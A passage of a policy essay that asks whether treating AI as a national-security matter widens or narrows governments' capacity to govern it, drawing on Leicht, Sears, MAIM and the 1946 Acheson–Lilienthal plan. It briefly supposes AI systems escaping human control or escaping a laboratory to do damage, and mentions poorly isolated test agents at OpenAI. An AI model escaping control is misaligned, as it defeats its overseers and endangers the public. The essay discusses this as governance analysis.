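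Much of the research on whether rules slow innovation concerns environmental law. One review that Abiri cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But car makers that had to cut emissions are an imperfect guide to AI laboratories, and a duty to report incidents surely affects innovation differently from a duty to wait for a licence.

Abiri's third objection is that models built in haste also help a country's enemies, first with disinformation and cyberattacks and later with biological weapons. In the long run, nobody may be able to control the models. A government might accept all this and still want to be first if it expects a rival to build the same systems with weaker safeguards. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is such a rival yet, because it does not appear set on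 racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If they are right, an American race could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat. But outsiders can't see China's plans clearly, and those plans could change.

### Secrets, standards and rivals

Secrecy can widen the gap even if no one repeals a rule. Leicht points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that once the most important facts are secret, officials can dismiss outside experts by saying those experts don't know what the systems can really do. Officials can also keep a decision about acceptable risk from public scrutiny by calling it a matter of national security.

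The objection is that AI companies already keep most of these facts to themselves. If ten officials with security clearance know that a model is dangerous, public bodies know more than if only the developer knew. However, secrecy may fail to keep the facts from adversaries. Soviet spies obtained important information from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a capable state could likewise steal the weights of an advanced AI model. A foreign intelligence service might then have the model while a civilian regulator at home was still waiting for clearance.

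Security language may also lower the safety standards that officials demand. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare today's debate with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that engineers should estimate a risk and society should then decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now do both. They argue that these groups use talk of an arms race and human extinction to rush unreliable AI into military use.

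Starr did his work during a real arms race, so Khlaaf and Myers West's own example shows that rivalry and strict standards can exist together. On their account, the change is in who sets the standard. Taking extinction seriously does not have to loosen the standard either. Starr suggested that nuclear power should expose a person to a yearly risk of death of at most about one in 10,000. For extinction from AI, the median estimate of the experts FRI surveyed in 2022 works out to about four times that yearly limit, and the superforecasters' to about half of it. Khlaaf and Myers West consider such estimates speculative, but anyone who believes the higher one has a reason to demand stricter standards than Starr did.

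Rivals may also stop cooperating against dangers they share. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that this could happen even if everyone understands the danger, because leaders who see a conflict as a struggle for existence may prefer a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. The US–China dialogue shows that rivals can still agree to talk and exchange warnings, but neither government has agreed to hold back a model, which could mean giving up an advantage.

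### Predictions that help to come true

Leicht thinks that people who predict securitisation help to bring it about. The process begins when influential people say that national security agencies will soon take charge of AI. Several of them would benefit if that happened. Established AI companies would be harder to displace once they became defence contractors. Firms that sell AI to armies would win contracts. Safety advocates might persuade Republicans who would never vote to regulate a commercial technology to make a strategic one safer. Think tanks and officials then rewrite their proposals in security terms to avoid being left out. Eventually people have put so much money and policy work into preparing for securitisation that hardly anyone asks whether it is a good idea.

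When Leicht wrote this in March 2025, he saw little sign that the American government was taking over AI. Defence contracts were small, and Trump had presented a huge investment in computing for OpenAI almost entirely as a civilian project. Security agencies have since gained formal roles, which fits his warning. But they gained them after AI models had become much better at breaking into computers, rather than after influential essays, as we would expect if predictions were the main cause. The predictions were probably at most a secondary cause in this case.

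Leicht also calls securitisation irreversible. The reversals over chip exports show that this is too strong, though a government can probably allow a sale again more easily than it can release secret test results or close an office with its own budget.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy, applies the same idea to the AI race, which becomes more real as governments act on it. Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, writes that the wish to win draws attention away from institutions, safeguards and preparing the public. Verity Harding adds that the framing encourages nationalism and sidelines middle powers such as Britain. By contrast, Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that countries lose influence when they grow complacent about new technology. A government would therefore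 still have to compete even if it stopped talking about a race.

### The best case for a security lens

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest case for treating AI as a security problem. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which had won a defence contract. They start from three dangers: a rival state that gains overwhelming power through AI, terrorists who use AI to make weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. They argue that voluntary pauses by companies will not stop the competition, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. In their view, governments will accept restraint only if it serves their own survival.

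Their plan for the leading powers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they model on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate everyone else, its rivals would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. They would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks on the training run or, at the extreme, strikes on the data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to build one. Hendrycks and his co-authors would keep the arrangement stable by making data centres more transparent, moving them away from cities and telling rivals in advance which actions would bring which response.

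MAIM is attractive because it requires no treaty, inspectors or trust, but it depends on a state knowing what its rival is building. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that estimates of them are often wrong. A government could therefore bomb an ordinary data centre, or fail to notice a dangerous one. MAIM also does nothing about carelessness at home. A threat of sabotage from Beijing would not have made OpenAI isolate its test agents properly in July 2026, but an official with the power to order better isolation might have.

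The part of the strategy that deals with terrorists is easier to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where advanced chips are, stop smugglers, protect model weights from theft and give companies reasons to block malicious users. Customs officers and intelligence services already do similar work for nuclear materials, and they can get information from informants and intercepted messages that a civilian regulator would never see.

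Treating AI as a security matter can also release a great deal of money. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP. That share would be roughly $120 billion a year today, thousands of times what Congress set aside for the federal AI testing institute in 2024. But the Manhattan Project's money went towards building a bomb rather than controlling one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Such a programme would raise the amount of capacity needed to govern AI much faster than it added inspectors.

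### Which gains reach civilian regulators?

Britain offers the most encouraging example of money and staff going into AI governance. The AI Security Institute has "security" in its name and works with the Home Office, but it belongs to the science ministry and publishes many of its findings, so regulators anywhere can read its report on Claude Mythos Preview. The security label does not fully explain this progress, since the institute was already hiring specialists and testing models under its old name.

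A security agency can also take staff from a civilian one. If the NSA hired ten engineers from the federal testing centre, the American government would employ as many AI experts as before, but the public might learn less from their work.

Of the gains from securitisation, secret information is the hardest to share. By December, the authorities that had gone furthest in holding frontier developers to account were California's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI, and the European Commission, which can fine the company. The June 2026 order on cyber tests gives neither a right to the NSA's results. Even if an agency shared a classified finding, a prosecutor might struggle to use it in open court.

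The Super Intelligence Force responded quickly to the visa forms, but because there was no penalty, its speed helped with making decisions and hardly helped with enforcing them. In the United States, then, securitisation has so far helped the government most in noticing dangers, which was already the strongest part of its governance capacity.

Civilians can still benefit from measures that a state takes for selfish reasons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears an attack on its own territory and so makes AI developers limit what their models can do in biology. Those limits protect other countries too. If the United States made its companies guard their model weights more closely to keep them from China, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that national measures can be a first step towards global ones,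 as when states gave up biological weapons programmes for their own reasons and later negotiated a ban.

They add that the effect of securitisation depends on what a government regards as the danger, which probably matters more than anything else in this debate. If it is the technology, the government's security measures tend to make everyone safer, but if it is a rival, the government may build the technology faster.

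### Why the nation usually wins over humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, studied how governments choose between these two ways of seeing a threat. In his dissertation, whose abstract is reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears*, he asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. He used the term "macrosecuritisation failure" for cases in which someone with authority warns that humanity's survival is at stake and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to remove the danger.

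Sears's answer was great-power rivalry. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the strongest states agree. When their leaders think mainly about national survival, they fear each other more than the shared danger. He thought this was more likely when the balance of power was unstable, when advocates of national security had more influence at home, and when leaders personally saw the other side as the greater threat. His detailed case studies covered atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and AI since 2014.

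*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", lists ten cases that Sears considered and names four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. States reached agreements on biological weapons and non-proliferation during the Cold War, so rivalry makes success harder but does not rule it out. Biological weapons are a rather doubtful success, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme.

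Ten cases are too few to show that rivalry was the cause. Leaders might have chosen national security because they were never convinced that humanity was in danger, in which case rivalry would be only part of the explanation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, arguing that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent conditions to live with instead of problems to solve. If they are right, better relations between Washington and Beijing would help less than Sears's theory suggests.

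### The atomic plan of 1946

In early 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority, rather than any country, should control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous atomic work. The committee had concluded that inspection alone would not work, because the same uranium and much of the same equipment can serve a power station or a bomb. Under its plan, inspectors would not have to guess what a national plant was for, because the discovery of any secret plant would be a warning in itself.

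Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Lewis-Jones quotes him in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Baruch had added penalties that no state could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss control.

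The order of steps in each side's plan left the other side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own atomic programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A UN commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

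Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews research that gives several reasons for the failure, including secrecy, concern for sovereignty, domestic politics and a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. Much of this fits Sears's theory, but it is doubtful that a fairer offer would have succeeded. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The same summary describes the bomb as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, because people disagreed about how dangerous it was while they could still have given it up, and by the time they agreed, states had organised their defence around it.

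AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways, some of which make it harder to control. Governments can measure and guard uranium, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, though they also run hospital software and customer service. An international authority could take over all uranium enrichment but could hardly take over all computing, and there is no agreement on which AI work is dangerous enough to reserve for it. Private companies, not governments, build the leading models. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause anything as bad.

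Other differences from the nuclear case help. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, so any freeze would have favoured it. Chinese AI is close enough to American AI that a limit on both sides could look fairer, provided it did not preserve America's advantage in chips. Unlike a bomb, an AI agent could also escape from an American laboratory by itself and do damage in China, so each government has a selfish reason to want the other's systems to be safe. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw limits on further spread as in their own interest. Shared fear of losing control of AI could make a similar agreement possible, but only if both governments believe the danger is real.

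### Three ways to treat the same danger

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Governments could treat this as a risk to manage, a matter for ordinary politics or a threat to humanity.

With a risk-based approach, officials would set a limit on what such models may do, add a safety margin and test again after every update. They could do this without an enemy or an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer this approach to one based on threats, because rival states can cooperate on risks more easily. But it may lead people to see insecurity as permanent and accept constant monitoring of themselves and others. It might also be too slow if somebody were already using the model to make the virus.

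Desecuritisation would return the decision to ordinary politics. A health or product regulator would weigh the danger against the model's medical uses, explain its decision in public and defend it in court. Leicht favours something like this, with civilian law governing the risks and only limited military purchases. He expects it to bring more disorder but also more openness. This approach would work badly where the evidence came from a spy, so intelligence agencies would still need some way to warn the regulator.

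Securitisation on behalf of humanity would present the virus as an emergency for everyone and might justify a worldwide ban on such models. *Against Aschenbrenner* suggests this would probably be safer in the long run than the alternatives, if it succeeded. The history Sears studied gives little reason to expect success. Lewis-Jones proposes "common security" among the great powers, which would at least address their rivalry directly. But extraordinary powers can be abused whoever they are meant to protect. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that securitisation of non-military problems is associated with stronger executives, secrecy and suspended rights. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether security for humanity would protect people or globalise power.

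A risk-based system under civilian control looks like the best of these for most AI dangers, with security agencies handling a few tasks such as catching spies and smugglers. It depends least on trust between rivals, and a court or a later parliament can correct its mistakes. A worldwide emergency power would be worth its dangers only if the risk of extinction were high and imminent and the governments holding the power could be trusted.

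### What would decide between the two arguments?

Both sides could cite the same new security agency as evidence, so it is more useful to watch what the agency does over several years.

| What to observe | If securitisation helps to close the gap | If securitisation widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Agencies publish them or pass them to civilian regulators before a model's release | Agencies keep them secret, and regulators learn of dangers from incidents |
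| Binding powers | Officials can make domestic developers fix a dangerous system, and courts can review their orders | New powers apply only to rivals, or let companies avoid civilian rules |
| Civilian bodies | Their staff, budgets and legal powers grow alongside those of security agencies | They lose staff, cases or authority to security agencies |
| Reasons for weaker rules | Legislators keep safety duties even when opponents warn of China | Legislators repeal or block duties mainly because of China |

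None of these is decisive alone. An agency might publish nothing for a year because it had found nothing serious, and a government might close a civilian office to save money. Binding powers are the easiest to misread, because a power to stop exports does not protect people at home who use a faulty model.

Comparisons over time could show which came first. If civilian regulators began to fall behind before security agencies became involved, securitisation may be a response to the gap rather than a cause. A fairer test would compare countries with similar AI industries but different degrees of security involvement. However, only the United States and China have a large number of frontier developers, and they differ in many other ways.

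The most informative single case would be a model that an intelligence agency found dangerous before release. If the agency told a civilian authority in time for it to make the developer fix the problem, secret expertise would have protected the public. If the agency kept the finding to itself and the developer released the model, the government would have known about the danger, but that knowledge would not have helped the regulator.
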